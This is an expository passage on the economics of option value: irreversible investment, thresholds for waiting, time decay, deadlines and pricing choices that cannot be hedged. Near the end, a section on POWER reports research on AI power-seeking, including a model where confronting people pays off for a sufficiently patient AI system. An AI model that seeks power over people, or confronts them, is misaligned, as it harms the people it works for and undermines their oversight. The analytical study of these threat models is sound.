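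That leaves agents whose goals do not apply to the time after they lapse. One way to model them is to score each outcome by the goal the agent will have when it occurs. The graduate then gets 10 whether she becomes a contented doctor or a contented lawyer, so she has no reason to bind herself. But a commenter in the thread pointed out that an agent following this rule would want to switch at once to a very easy goal. Southan replied to a similar point that his argument does not assume that agents maximise satisfaction this way. Until someone specifies another rule, however, we cannot calculate what keeping both careers open is worth to such an agent.

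## When to commit: the value of waiting before an irreversible step

An agent that expects to learn something useful has a reason to keep its choices open, but it must eventually give up some options to benefit from others. The graduate with a place at medical school must at some point give up law to become a doctor, and the longer she waits, the fewer years she has left for either career. Economists began to study the timing of such irreversible steps in the 1970s, starting with decisions about whether to develop wilderness.

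### Land that nobody can restore

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published a model of this problem, and Claude Henry published a similar one in the same year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model in its simplest form. A planner decides whether to develop a tract of land now or preserve it. She can't undo development, but if she preserves the land, she can decide again later, when she will know what each use is worth.

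Suppose the land will be worth 12 in the later period if developed, and either 20 or 0, with equal probability, if preserved. Developing now also brings in 3 before then. A planner who works only with averages values preserved land at 10, so she develops at once and expects 15. If she instead preserves the land, finds out what it is worth and then picks the better use, she gets either 20 or 12, an average of 16, so she should wait.

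Write $B_d$ and $B_p$ for the later worth of the developed and the preserved land. The prospect of learning makes preservation more valuable by

$$E[\max(B_d, B_p)] - \max(E[B_d], E[B_p])$$

which is 16 minus 12, or 4. Arrow and Fisher called this the quasi-option value. It is the gap between the two sides of $E[\max] \geq \max E$, so it is never negative, and it doesn't depend on risk aversion. The planner should develop now only if doing so brings in more than 4 in the first period. Henry called the resulting lean towards preservation the irreversibility effect. If she could restore the land for nothing, she would develop it now, collect the 3 and still choose freely later, for an average of 19. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, gives three conditions for quasi-option value in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn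 more.

In this example, quasi-option value differs from the value of being able to postpone an investment, as Dixit and Pindyck define it, although Fisher argues that the two are the same. The quasi-option value is 4, which is what the planner gains from learning if she waits. If she had to decide now or never, she would develop and get 15. Being able to postpone gets her 16, so it is worth only 1, which is the 4 she gains from learning minus the 3 she gives up by waiting. The two values are equal only if she would have postponed development even without the prospect of news.

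### Only bad news matters

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) applies the same reasoning to a factory that costs \$800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for \$100 today. Next year the price will go to \$150 or \$50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the factory is worth \$1,100 on average, so building it now gains \$300. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, it gains an average of \$386 in today's money. Under the usual rule of investing whenever the net present value is above zero, the firm would build too early.

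*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) derives a simple test for such cases. A firm should invest now only if the cost of delay is greater than the chance that next period's news will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the average size of that mistake. For the widget factory, delay costs \$30 in next year's money, because the firm misses \$110 from a widget sold today, including interest, but saves \$80 of interest on the \$800. If the price falls, the firm will have paid \$800 for a factory worth \$550, a loss of \$250. The chance of this is one half, so the expected loss is \$125, which is \$95 more than the cost of delay. That \$95 is worth \$86 today, which is the difference between the value of waiting (\$386) and the value of investing now (\$300).

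The higher price of \$150 does not enter this calculation. If the good price were \$300, building now would gain \$1,050 and waiting \$1,136, and the difference would still be \$86. But if the bad price were \$70 instead of \$50, the expected mistake would shrink to \$15 and the firm should build at once. Economists call this the bad news principle. Good news makes the opportunity more valuable, but the firm would profit from it whether it built now or waited. *More on Bernanke's “Bad News Principle”* extends the point to modern investment models, where the threshold for investing may stay the same if only sufficiently high profits change.

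The test also shows how reversible a step must be before acting now is better than waiting. If the firm could sell the factory next year for more than \$740, the expected mistake would fall below \$30, and it should build now. Few factories keep that much of their value. Pindyck notes that a steel plant is useful only for making steel, so its resale value falls just when its owner would want to sell, and that even new cars and computers resell for well below what they cost.

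### How far above its cost

The widget price moves only once, whereas in the standard model the project's value keeps changing, so the firm always has more to learn and needs a rule for when to stop waiting. McDonald and Siegel's *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), the working paper behind their 1986 article, begins with a canal through the Everglades. The government could postpone the canal, but it could not undo the damage to the wetland once it had built the canal.

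Let $V$ be the value of the finished project and $I$ its cost, which the firm cannot recover. $V$ changes by random percentages with volatility $\sigma$. The finished project pays its owner a fraction $\delta$ of its value each year, and the firm misses these payments while it waits. The interest rate is $r$, the opportunity never expires, and the firm is risk-neutral.

Suppose the firm decides to invest when $V$ first reaches some higher level $C$. It will gain $C - I$, but only at an unknown later date, if at all. McDonald and Siegel show that discounting for this delay multiplies the gain, on average, by $(V/C)^\beta$, where $\beta$ is a number above 1. Today the plan is therefore worth

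$$F = (C - I)\left(\frac{V}{C}\right)^{\beta}$$

A higher $C$ means a larger gain but a longer wait. $F$ is largest where its slope in $C$ is zero, which happens when $C = \beta(C - I)$. Solving for $C$ gives the investment threshold:

$$V^* = \frac{\beta}{\beta - 1}\, I$$

The value of $\beta$ comes from the return on waiting. An unused option pays nothing, so its value has to grow at the interest rate on average. $V$ itself grows at $r - \delta$ on average, and so $V^\beta$ grows at $(r-\delta)\beta + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\beta(\beta-1)$. Setting this equal to $r$ and taking the positive solution gives

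$$\beta = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{r-\delta}{\sigma^2} + \sqrt{\left(\frac{r-\delta}{\sigma^2} - \frac{1}{2}\right)^2 + \frac{2r}{\sigma^2}}$$

With $r$ and $\delta$ both at 4% and a volatility of 20%, $\beta$ is exactly 2, so the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. At a volatility of 40%, $\beta$ is about 1.37 and the threshold rises to 3.7 times the cost. At zero volatility, with the same rates, the threshold equals the cost, as in the net-present-value rule. McDonald and Siegel found that even when a project's value is expected to fall by 25% over the next year, it can be best to wait until that value exceeds the cost by as much as 20%.

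Pindyck gets the same formula from replication and from dynamic programming, except that dynamic programming replaces $r$ with a discount rate the firm chooses. The rule therefore still applies without a market, although an agent that dislikes risk it cannot hedge will have a different threshold.

### What waiting costs

Merton proved in 1973 that a call on a share that pays no dividends is never worth exercising early. Suppose the share trades at 100, the strike is 80, the call has a year to run and the interest rate is 5%. A holder who exercises now pays 80 and owns the share. If she waits and puts the 80 in the bank, she will have 84 in a year. If the share is then worth more than 80, she can buy it for 80 and keep the other 4. If it is worth less, she keeps the 84. She does better by waiting in either case. A dividend changes this because it goes to the owner of the share, not the holder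 of the call, and a large enough dividend makes early exercise worthwhile.

In the model of McDonald and Siegel, $\delta$ has the role of the dividend. With an interest rate of 4% and a volatility of 20%, the threshold depends on it as follows:

| Yield missed each year by waiting | Invest when the project is worth |
|---|---|
| 8% | 1.4 times its cost |
| 4% | 2.0 times |
| 2% | 3.4 times |
| 1% | 6.4 times |
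| 0 | never |

An agent that loses nothing by waiting and has no deadline never acts. However valuable its options are, when it uses them depends on what it could lose by waiting, such as income, years of a career, or an opportunity that a rival may take first.

Losing nothing by waiting is hard, because an impatient agent also loses from the delay itself. When an agent uses its own discount rate, $\delta$ is that rate minus the average growth rate of the project's value, so the agent loses nothing only if the value grows on average as fast as the agent discounts. An agent that discounts the future at 4% a year and is waiting for something that doesn't grow loses 4% a year, even if the finished project would pay it nothing along the way.

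More patient agents should therefore wait for a much higher project value before acting. Take a project whose value has no trend and a volatility of 20% a year. An agent with a yearly discount factor of 0.9 should wait until the project is worth about 1.5 times its cost. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold is 3.7 times the cost, and with 0.999 it is about 22 times. As the discount factor approaches 1, the threshold rises without limit. This delay comes entirely from uncertainty about the project's value $V$, unlike the waiting in Gallow's prize game, where the agent already knows which prize it wants.

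### Worth more, used less

Volatility raises the value of an option to invest, and it also raises the threshold for using it. With $r$ and $\delta$ at 4% and a project that is worth exactly its cost of 1 today, the model gives these figures:

| Volatility | Threshold | Value of the option | Chance of ever investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 | 0.13 | 70% |
| 20% | 2.0 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 30% | 2.8 | 0.36 | 36% |
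| 40% | 3.7 | 0.45 | 27% |

The last column gives the chance that the project's value ever reaches the threshold, which is one divided by the threshold. The value does not grow on average here, and if it never reaches the threshold, it eventually falls towards zero. With a threshold of 2, for example, the chance of reaching it must be one half for the average to stay at 1. When volatility doubles from 20% to 40%, the option's value rises by 80%, but the chance that its owner will ever use it falls by almost half.

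Pindyck sees this pattern in the oil industry of the mid-1980s, when prices fell but became less predictable, and companies paid more than ever for offshore leases while spending less on developing them. *Irreversible Investment, Capacity Choice, and the Value of the Firm* (1986) models a firm that chooses how much capacity to build. At one level of demand, the firm would install 1.5 units if future demand were certain but only 0.67 units at a volatility of 20%. It was nevertheless worth more in the uncertain case, and over half of its value came from capacity it had not yet built. An observer therefore could not judge how active such a firm would be from the value of its options.

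Having more options can also delay the use of any of them. *Irreversible Investment in Alternative Projects* (Décamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve, 2003) studies an investor who can build either a cheap gas plant or a larger, more expensive nuclear one. If the electricity price is near the point where the two are equally attractive, the investor should wait to see which way it moves before building either. This holds even at some prices where the investor would build at once if only one plant were available.

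The widget factory can illustrate this. Suppose a small factory costs \$300 and makes one widget a year, a large one costs \$1,250 and makes two, and the firm can build only one of them. Widget prices move as before, and the gains in today's dollars are:

| Factories on offer | Build the best now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Small only | 800 | 727 |
| Large only | 950 | 932 |
| Either one | 950 | 1,045 |

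The firm builds now if only one factory is on offer, but waits if it can choose between the two. Good news then matters as well as bad, because the small factory would be a mistake if the price turned out high, and the large one if it turned out low. Bernanke describes a similar case in an energy-importing country after the exporters have formed a cartel. If investors don't know how long the cartel will last, they may postpone both energy-saving and energy-using equipment, although either would pay better than holding back.

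### When learning is a reason to act

In the land example, the planner can't use new information once she has developed the land, so the prospect of learning can only strengthen the case for preserving it. But the economist Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that when an agent chooses how large a step to take, the prospect of better information may lead it to keep either more flexibility or less.

Suppose an agent has 10 units of money, which it can spend today or save. One of two diseases will arrive next year, and a vaccine against each costs 5. If the agent won't learn in time which disease is coming, it has to save all 10 and buy both vaccines. If it will learn before it buys, it can save 5 and irreversibly spend the other 5 today. Expecting information leads the agent to take a larger irreversible step, because it can still use the information afterwards. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and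 the concept of option value*, likewise found that some conclusions about quasi-option value need changing when development can be partial rather than all or nothing.

The case for waiting also assumes that new information will arrive without any action. The graduate may have to study medicine to learn whether she likes it, just as the firm in an earlier example had to build a first plant at a loss to learn the demand for its second. Pindyck's *Investments of Uncertain Cost* separates two kinds of uncertainty about a project's cost. Prices of labour and materials change whether or not the firm builds, but the firm learns how much time, effort and material the job will take only as the work proceeds.

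Suppose a finished project is worth 100 and will cost either 60 or 180 in total, with equal probability. The average cost of 120 exceeds the project's value, but the firm should still start if spending the first 20 reveals the true cost. Half the time it finishes and gains 40, and half the time it stops and loses 20, so it gains 10 on average. If the possible costs were 40 and 200 instead, with the same average, it would gain 20 on average. Greater uncertainty of this kind strengthens the case for starting, since waiting would not reveal the cost.

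Many decisions contain both kinds of uncertainty. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models a firm that can adopt AI fully now, run a small pilot, or wait. The quality of AI systems in the next period is uncertain, and the firm will observe it whatever it does. Full adoption costs 2 and earns money at once, but the installed system benefits from only part of the later progress in AI. A pilot costs 0.12 and earns nothing at first, but it makes the firm better at using AI if it adopts later. With today's AI quality set at 1, Tewari calculates these values:

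| Expected AI quality next period | Share of later progress captured | Adopt now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.10 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.16 |

Faster progress can make adopting now less attractive relative to piloting or waiting. When the installed system captures only 20% of later progress, raising expected quality from 1.8 to 2.4 adds 0.12 to the value of adopting now but 0.61 to the value of a pilot. With average future quality held fixed, uncertainty about it raises the value of piloting and waiting but not of adopting now. A pilot is better than waiting only if it costs less than it is expected to add to the value of adopting later. In the first row, it must cost less than about 0.22.

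The numbers are illustrations, not estimates, and Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI companies. The model also assumes that a pilot yields a known gain in skill but no information about whether AI suits the firm, though firms often run pilots to find that out. Tewari acknowledges this limitation and expects that such information would give experiments a second source of value. The model does show that a small step can be worth taking now for the same reason that a large one is worth postponing, which is that the firm can still decline to adopt AI if it turns out badly.

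### Whether firms behave this way

In 2014, Ryan Kellogg tested the theory on oil drilling in Texas, a good case because a company can postpone a well but cannot undrill it. He modelled the company's decision over time and compared the model's predictions with actual drilling as the expected volatility of the oil price changed. Drilling responded to volatility about as much as the theory prescribes, and ignoring volatility would have cost the companies a significant amount. Implied volatility, taken from options on oil futures, explained their behaviour better than measures based on past prices. These results support the theory, but they give less support for applying it to agents that have no implied volatility to consult.

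*When are real options exercised?* (Moel and Tufano, 1999) followed 285 North American gold mines from 1988 to 1997. Closing and reopening a mine both cost money, so theory predicts two price thresholds. An owner should close an open mine only when the gold price falls well below the running cost, and reopen a closed one only when the price rises well above it. At prices in between, an open mine stays open and a closed one stays closed. Higher volatility should push the thresholds further apart.

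Of the 285 mines, 213 closed at least once, but many closed for reasons such as flooding, strikes or exhausted reserves. Moel and Tufano counted 86 closings that the owners attributed to the low gold price and only 10 reopenings for economic reasons, so the data provide much more evidence about closing than about reopening. Whether a mine was open depended on the level and volatility of the gold price, on interest rates, and on the mine's own costs and reserves. It also depended strongly on whether the mine had been open or closed before, as the separate thresholds for closing and reopening imply.

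The effect of volatility counts against a simpler explanation, that managers recalculate net present value every year and act on its sign. But Moel and Tufano acknowledge that their tests generally cannot tell option pricing apart from other models of flexible decisions, including ones in which managers use their own probabilities and attitude to risk. This weakness makes the evidence more useful for an agent without a market, because the behaviour of the mines fits the logic of waiting whether or not anyone could replicate the option. A more serious weakness is that almost any reluctance to close a mine can be explained as a high closing cost. Moel and Tufano also found that owners considered the profitability of their other mines and businesses, which the theory gives them no reason to do. In the draft they claim "strong support" for the real-options model, but in the abstract of the article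 published in 2002 they call it only a useful descriptor of what mines do.

Evidence from other industries is consistent with this but less specific. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* used a panel of US manufacturers and found that firms invest less when uncertainty is higher, as theories of irreversible investment predict. *Real Option Exercise* (Decaire, Gilje and Taillard, 2020) used data on individual projects and found that the decisions of a firm's peers explain when it exercises its options just as well as volatility and similar variables do. This may be because a neighbour's well reveals something about the rock under both sites. Each firm would then have another reason to let others drill first, one that the threshold for a single investor leaves out.

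## Loss of value as a deadline nears

The investment thresholds of McDonald and Siegel assume an opportunity that never expires. Most listed options do expire, and they lose time value on the way. For a share at 100 with a volatility of 20% and no interest, the Black–Scholes formula gives calls these time values:

| Time left | Strike 80 | Strike 100 | Strike 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.19 | 7.97 | 2.15 |
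| 3 months | 0.04 | 3.99 | 0.15 |
| 1 month | 0.00 | 2.30 | 0.00 |
| 1 week | 0.00 | 1.11 | 0.00 |

Traders call this loss time decay. It happens because the share has less time to move, which leaves the holder less uncertainty to profit from. At zero interest, volatility and time enter the formula only as the product $\sigma\sqrt{T}$. Cutting the time to a quarter therefore has the same effect as halving the volatility, and a call with a year left at 10% volatility is also worth 4.0. At strikes of 80 and 120, the time value disappears much earlier, because a share at 100 is very unlikely to move by 20 within a month, so the holder already knows whether she will exercise.

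The square-root rule is older than the Black–Scholes formula. Samuelson (1965) traces it to the French mathematician Louis Bachelier and finds it a good approximation for short-lived warrants, which are options that a company issues on its own shares. It fails for very long-lived ones. It would value a call with a strike of 100 and 400 years left at about 160, which is more than the share's price of 100, while the Black–Scholes formula gives 95.

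### What the holder gets in return

Black and Scholes note that an option normally loses value as expiry approaches if the share price does not change. If the share has no trend, the average value of the one-year call nine months from now, over all the prices the share might reach, is still 8.0. The call's value falls to 4.0 only if the share is back at 100 then, and gains at other share prices offset that loss on average.

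The Black–Scholes model makes this exact. Write $\Theta$ for the yearly change in the option's value while the share price stays put, and $\Gamma$ for the curvature of the option's value as the share price changes. At zero interest,

$$\Theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 S^2\,\Gamma = 0$$

The call with a strike of 100 and one month left loses about 0.04 a day. Its holder can offset small moves in the share price by also selling short about half a share. If the share price then doesn't move for a day, she loses the 0.04. If it moves by 2 in either direction, the call's curvature earns her 0.14, leaving her 0.10 ahead. She breaks even at a move of about 1.05, which is the standard deviation of the share's daily price change. If she adjusts the short position often enough, her small gains and losses add up to zero by expiry, provided that the share price doesn't jump and its volatility really is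 20%. If the true volatility were 10%, she would recover only a quarter of the decay.

Without the short position, a fall of 1.05 would cost her about 0.5, more than ten times the day's decay. An agent that can't hedge is exposed in the same way. If the agent's probabilities are right and it doesn't discount the future, its gains and losses still balance on average, because the value of its options today is the average of what they could be worth tomorrow. But they may not balance in a particular case. For example, the graduate may keep medicine and law open for a year and learn nothing about either. If she overestimated how much she would learn in a year, she will lose on average.

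### A fixed end

Suppose the graduate instead looks for a job and gets one offer a month, equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 to her. She can't go back to an offer she has refused. If no more offers will come, she should take whatever she gets. If one more will come, refusing is worth 50 on average, so she should take only offers above 50. If two more will come, refusing is worth 62.5, because half the time the next offer beats 50 and averages 75, and otherwise she goes on to the last one. Working backwards gives the lowest offer she should take:

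| Offers still to come | Lowest acceptable offer |
|---|---|
| 9 | 85 |
| 5 | 78 |
| 2 | 63 |
| 1 | 50 |
| 0 | 0 |

An agent's right to refuse loses value as the deadline approaches, and the agent becomes more willing to give it up. American options behave the same way. Carr (1998), in *Randomization and the American Put*, points out that shortening a put's life makes it less valuable to keep but doesn't change what it pays when exercised, so the holder should exercise it at a share price that would earlier have been too high. On the last day, the holder either exercises the option or lets it lapse.

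Deadlines like this are common outside financial markets. Choi, Kwak and colleagues (2017), in *Decision Horizon and Idiosyncratic Risk*, list oil and gas licences in Alberta, which have initial terms of two, four or five years depending on the region, venture capital funds, which mostly last ten years, and the tenure clocks of academics. In their model, a risk-averse manager has several projects and a limited time to start them. Keeping a volatile project open is valuable because the project may improve, but this value shrinks as the deadline nears, while her dislike of risk stays the same. She therefore starts the most volatile projects first when the deadline is short, and the least volatile first when it is long.

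Choi and colleagues find a matching pattern among public companies from 1997 to 2015. Firms with shorter horizons had more volatile returns, excluding market movements, especially where insiders held much of the stock. The researchers could not observe horizons directly, so they used the threat from rivals' changing products as a proxy. Competition might make a firm's returns volatile even if it does not shorten managers' horizons.

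An agent can also take more risks with its own survival when its end is near. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until a known last step, and has one chance to take an extra 5 at a 10% risk of losing all its later earnings. With 100 steps left, the expected loss is 10, more than the extra 5, so it should decline. With fewer than 50 left, it should accept. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) finds a similar shift in a model of agents that must keep a budget from running out. These agents seek risk when the horizon is short and become neutral or averse to it as the horizon grows. According to the paper, this shift can bring an agent into conflict with the person it works for, if that person cares about a longer period than the agent plans for.

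### No end, or a random one

An option that never expires has no time decay. If the share price is the same next year as today, the option's value will be too, because the holder has just as much time left. The graduate would turn down every offer below 100 if offers never ran out and waiting had no downside.

Now suppose that each time she refuses an offer, there is a 10% chance that no more will come. Let $X$ be the next offer and $w$ the worth of refusing the present one. Then

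$$w = 0.9\,E[\max(X, w)]$$

which gives a $w$ of about 63. She should take any offer above 63, in the first month or the fiftieth. She can expect nine more offers however many she has already refused, so the end never gets closer on average. The same equation describes someone who is certain to get offers forever and has a discount factor of 0.9 per month. In general, *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) shows that a discount factor $\rho$ is equivalent to a random lifetime with a mean of $\rho/(1-\rho)$ periods, so 0.95 corresponds to 19. An agent that already discounts by $\gamma$ and survives each step with probability $s$ should simply use $s\gamma$.

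Carr used this equivalence to approximate the value of American puts. He replaced the fixed expiry date with a random one that is equally likely to arrive at any moment, however much time has passed. The put then has no time decay, and the share price at which its holder should exercise stays constant. When the random date arrives, the value drops at once to what exercise would pay, which Carr describes as the release of "pent up" decay. The put is worth substantially less than one with a fixed life of the same average length, because its holder must choose when to exercise without knowing how long she has. The graduate has the same problem. She can hold out for 85 if nine more offers are certain, but only for 63 if nine is just the average number expected.

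To approximate a put with a fixed expiry date more closely, Carr divided its life into many stages of random length. The total life becomes more predictable as the number of stages grows, and the asset price that triggers exercise changes in steps from one stage to the next instead of staying constant. An agent whose work passes through recognisable phases of uncertain length would similarly lose time value at the end of each phase instead of a little every day.

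A constant risk of being stopped makes an agent act sooner, even though it doesn't make the option lose value as time passes. In McDonald and Siegel's model, with the interest rate and the yield missed by waiting both at 4% and a volatility of 20%, the firm waits until the project is worth twice its cost. If there is also a 4% chance each year that the unused opportunity will vanish, the threshold drops to about 1.6 times the cost and stays there.

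Treating the risk as discounting assumes that the agent can't change it. If the graduate could halve her 10% risk, the value of her search just before an offer would rise from 70 to 76, so halving the risk is worth up to about 6 to her. Discounting also assumes that the agent knows the risk. An agent that starts out thinking every survival rate is equally likely should put its chance of surviving the next step at 10/11 after 9 safe steps and at 100/101 after 99, so its open choices become more valuable to it with age.

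Research on idealised learning agents expresses these differences through the effective horizon. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines this as the number of steps that contain all but a chosen small share of the total weight an agent places on the future. With that share set at 10%, three ways of weighting rewards give these horizons:

| Agent's age in steps | Equal weights until step 100 | Constant discount factor of 0.9 | Weights of $1/t^2$ at step $t$ |
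|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82 | 22 | about 90 |
| 50 | 46 | 22 | about 450 |
| 90 | 10 | 22 | about 810 |

*General Discounting versus Average Reward* recommends the weights in the last column because they do not require an artificial time scale. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* says a horizon that grows with age has some appeal, since people seldom seem to plan for more years than they have already lived.

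A horizon that moves with the agent also avoids decay, but it can prevent the agent from ever using its options. Suppose a prize is worth 10 today and grows by 1 each day, and an agent cares only about today and tomorrow. Today it plans to take 11 tomorrow, and tomorrow it will plan to take 12 the day after, so it never takes the prize. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) shows that such agents can behave very badly because their plans keep changing, whereas agents with a fixed lifetime or a constant discount factor stick to their plans.

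### When the news comes on one date

News about a share arrives a little each day, so an option on it loses value gradually. An agent may get its news all at once. Suppose an agent that doesn't discount can choose between a sure 10 and an even gamble on 0 or 20, and will learn the gamble's outcome on 1 June. Being free to wait adds 5 to its average result in January and still adds 5 on 31 May. On 1 June it learns the outcome and takes either 10 or 20, and waiting longer adds nothing.

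The effect of a deadline then depends on whether it falls before or after the news. The agent loses nothing if its last day to choose moves from December to July, but it loses the whole 5 if that day moves from July to May, even though the change is shorter. An agent estimating how fast its options will lose value therefore needs to know when it will learn something, and the number of days left is a poor guide to that.

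### Whether patience raises POWER

POWER, the normalised average of the best attainable result over many goals, uses a constant discount factor $\gamma$ and so has no time decay. An agent that returns to a state later has the same POWER there as before. It may seem that a more patient agent must have more POWER, since it can make use of futures further away. But patience gives it no new courses of action. It only changes how much each reward counts, and the effect of that depends on the state. With rewards independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the values are:

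| What the agent can do from the state | $\gamma$ near 0 | $\gamma = 0.5$ | $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\gamma$ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only stay there | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Stay, or move to a neighbour and stay there | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Stay, or visit a neighbour that sends it straight back | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Wait one step, then choose between two lasting states | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

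In the third row, patience lowers POWER because a patient agent also cares about the steps on which the neighbour sends it back. In the last row, patience raises POWER because the good choices come later.

Patience can also change which of two positions has more POWER. *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), an early version of their work on POWER, compares a state that offers two lasting choices immediately with one that offers three after a one-step delay. The second state has more POWER only if the discount factor $\gamma$ is above 2/3. In other environments, patience does not change the order. In an example from *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), most goals favour one action over a second, and the second over shutdown, at every discount factor.

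The total value of future rewards does rise with patience, since it equals POWER multiplied by $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. As $\gamma$ goes from 0.5 to 0.9, the gap in POWER between the state and the neighbour that sends the agent back to the state it can never leave narrows from 0.11 to 0.09, but the gap in total value widens from 0.11 to 0.79. Averaged over goals, an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ would give up about seven times as much immediate reward to be in the better state as an agent with $\gamma = 0.5$ would, even though that state's advantage per step is smaller.

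A one-time loss can therefore deter an impatient agent but not a patient one. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) derives a patience threshold for an AI system with no aversion to gaining power at people's expense. In its model, confronting people is worthwhile for the system only if its discount factor is above a critical value. The result depends on how much weight the system gives later rewards, and it doesn't require POWER to rise with patience.

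A fixed end would bring time decay back into these comparisons. Suppose an agent has a fixed number of steps left and weights them equally. From the state with two immediate choices, it averages 2/3 per step however many steps are left. From the state with three delayed choices, it averages 0.69 with four steps left, 2/3 with three, and 0.63 with two. The state with three choices is therefore better early on, but it becomes worse when too little time remains to use them.

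## Valuing a choice that cannot be traded or hedged

When no portfolio replicates an option, traders can still rule out some prices. If the share in the one-step example can end the year at 100 as well as at 120 or 80, half a share with 40 borrowed no longer copies the call. But it still costs 10 and always pays at least as much as the call. If the call cost more than 10, traders could sell it, buy this portfolio and make a sure profit. No cheaper portfolio covers the call in all three cases, so 10 is the upper bound. The lower bound is 0, the most a portfolio can cost if it never pays more than the call.

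The range is wider if the underlying asset has no market. Suppose a firm can buy an untraded project next year for 100, and the project will be worth 120 or 80. The option will pay 20 or 0, and the only way to be sure of covering that payoff is to hold 20 in cash. The bounds on the option's value are therefore 0 and 20, the same as its lowest and highest payoffs. A traded asset that usually moves with the project doesn't narrow them, because a portfolio that gains when the asset rises loses when it falls, and the project might still succeed when the asset falls.

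In 2000 John Cochrane and Jesús Saá-Requejo narrowed such ranges by also excluding prices that would give someone an implausibly good deal. They measured a deal by its Sharpe ratio, the expected gain above the interest rate divided by the standard deviation of that gain. If the three share prices are equally likely and no deal may have a ratio above 0.5, the range for the call shrinks from 0–10 to 4.3–9.0. With the same limit, the range for the untraded project at even odds shrinks from 0–20 to 5–15. At a price of 5, for example, a buyer would expect to gain 5 with a standard deviation of 10, which gives a ratio of 0.5.

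The wider bounds still hold for an agent with no market to trade in, provided that it wants money, because paying more than 20 for something that never yields more than 20 is a mistake whether or not anyone can exploit it. The narrower bounds don't apply to the graduate's place at medical school, because they depend on other traders buying whatever is underpriced, and nobody can buy the place.

### What one holder would accept

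An option's indifference value is the sure amount that a particular holder would accept in place of it. To calculate it, economists often assume exponential utility, in which a person ranks an amount of money $x$ by $-e^{-\gamma x}$ and a higher $\gamma$ means more risk aversion. If she can't hedge an option with an uncertain payoff $C$, its indifference value is

$$\pi = -\frac{1}{\gamma}\ln E\left[e^{-\gamma C}\right]$$

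Take the original 120/80 call at even odds and a holder with $\gamma = 0.05$. The term $e^{-\gamma C}$ is 0.37 if the call pays 20 and 1 if it pays nothing. The average is 0.68, which gives a value of 7.6. If she could hedge, the call would be worth its market price of 10. These are the values for wider spreads:

| Share next year | Call pays | Value if she can hedge | Value if she can't |
|---|---|---|---|
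| 120 or 80 | 20 or 0 | 10 | 7.6 |
| 140 or 60 | 40 or 0 | 20 | 11.3 |
| 180 or 20 | 80 or 0 | 40 | 13.5 |
| 200 or 0 | 100 or 0 | 50 | 13.7 |

The unhedged call is never worth more than 13.9 to her, however large the payoff, because she still has an even chance of getting nothing.

Without a hedge, the call's value to her also depends on the odds she assigns. If she thinks the share has a 70% chance of rising, the 120/80 call is worth 11.7 to her.

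Indifference values also don't add up the way prices do. Two of the 120/80 calls cost 20 in the market and together pay 40 or 0. A holder who can't hedge values the pair at 11.3. Since she values the first call at 7.6, she would pay only 3.7 for the second. If she already owned something that paid 20 when the share fell, adding one call would guarantee her 20 either way, and she would value that call at 12.4, more than its average payoff. An option's value to an agent therefore depends on what else the agent has at stake.

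Under exponential utility, a rich person and a poor one with the same $\gamma$ put the same value on the call. Alexander and Chen use a wider family of utility functions, in which tolerance for risk can change with wealth. They find that a large project can then be more or less attractive than a small one, depending on the investor.

A partial hedge recovers part of the lost value. Grasselli gives a formula for an investor who can trade an asset correlated with the project. Suppose the asset is equally likely to rise or fall by the same amount. With $\gamma = 0.05$, the 20-or-0 payoff is worth 7.6 at a correlation of 0, 8.1 at 0.5 and 9.5 at 0.9, and reaches 10 only at a correlation of 1. So an asset that tracks the project moderately well is not much use as a hedge. As risk aversion grows without limit, the value of an imperfectly hedged call falls to its lower bound of 0.

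### Separating market risks from private ones

Many projects combine risks that markets price with private risks that they don't. In Smith and Nau's integrated method, the firm first uses its own probabilities for the private risks to calculate an indifference value for each possible state of the market. It then averages those values using risk-neutral probabilities taken from market prices.

Suppose a firm has a licence to drill for gas next year, and drilling would cost 100. Gas sells for 10 a unit today and will sell for either 12 or 8 next year, and the interest rate is zero. The field holds 15 units or 5, with equal probability, and the firm will learn which before it decides whether to drill. If the gas price rises, the field is worth 180 or 60, so the licence yields 80 or 0. If the price falls, the field is worth 120 or 40, so the licence yields 20 or 0. With risk aversion $\gamma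 = 0.05$, the firm's indifference value is 13.5 if the price rises and 7.6 if it falls. The risk-neutral probability of a rise is one half, so the licence is worth the average of the two, about 10.5.

The firm can secure that figure by selling about 1.5 units of gas short today, which costs it 3 if the price rises and earns it 3 if the price falls. The result depends on the firm's estimate of the amount of gas, but not on its forecast of the gas price.

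For a company, this leaves the question of whose risk aversion to use. Ewald and Taub object that managers who maximise expected utility are not maximising the firm's market value, the standard goal in corporate finance. They propose a pricing rule for incomplete markets that lowers a payoff's value for risk shared with the whole market, but not for risk specific to the project. By that rule, an untraded payoff of 20 or 0 at even odds, unrelated to the market, is worth 10. This suits a company whose shareholders each own a little of many projects, but the graduate has only one career, so her own aversion to risk matters.

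### When more volatility lowers the value

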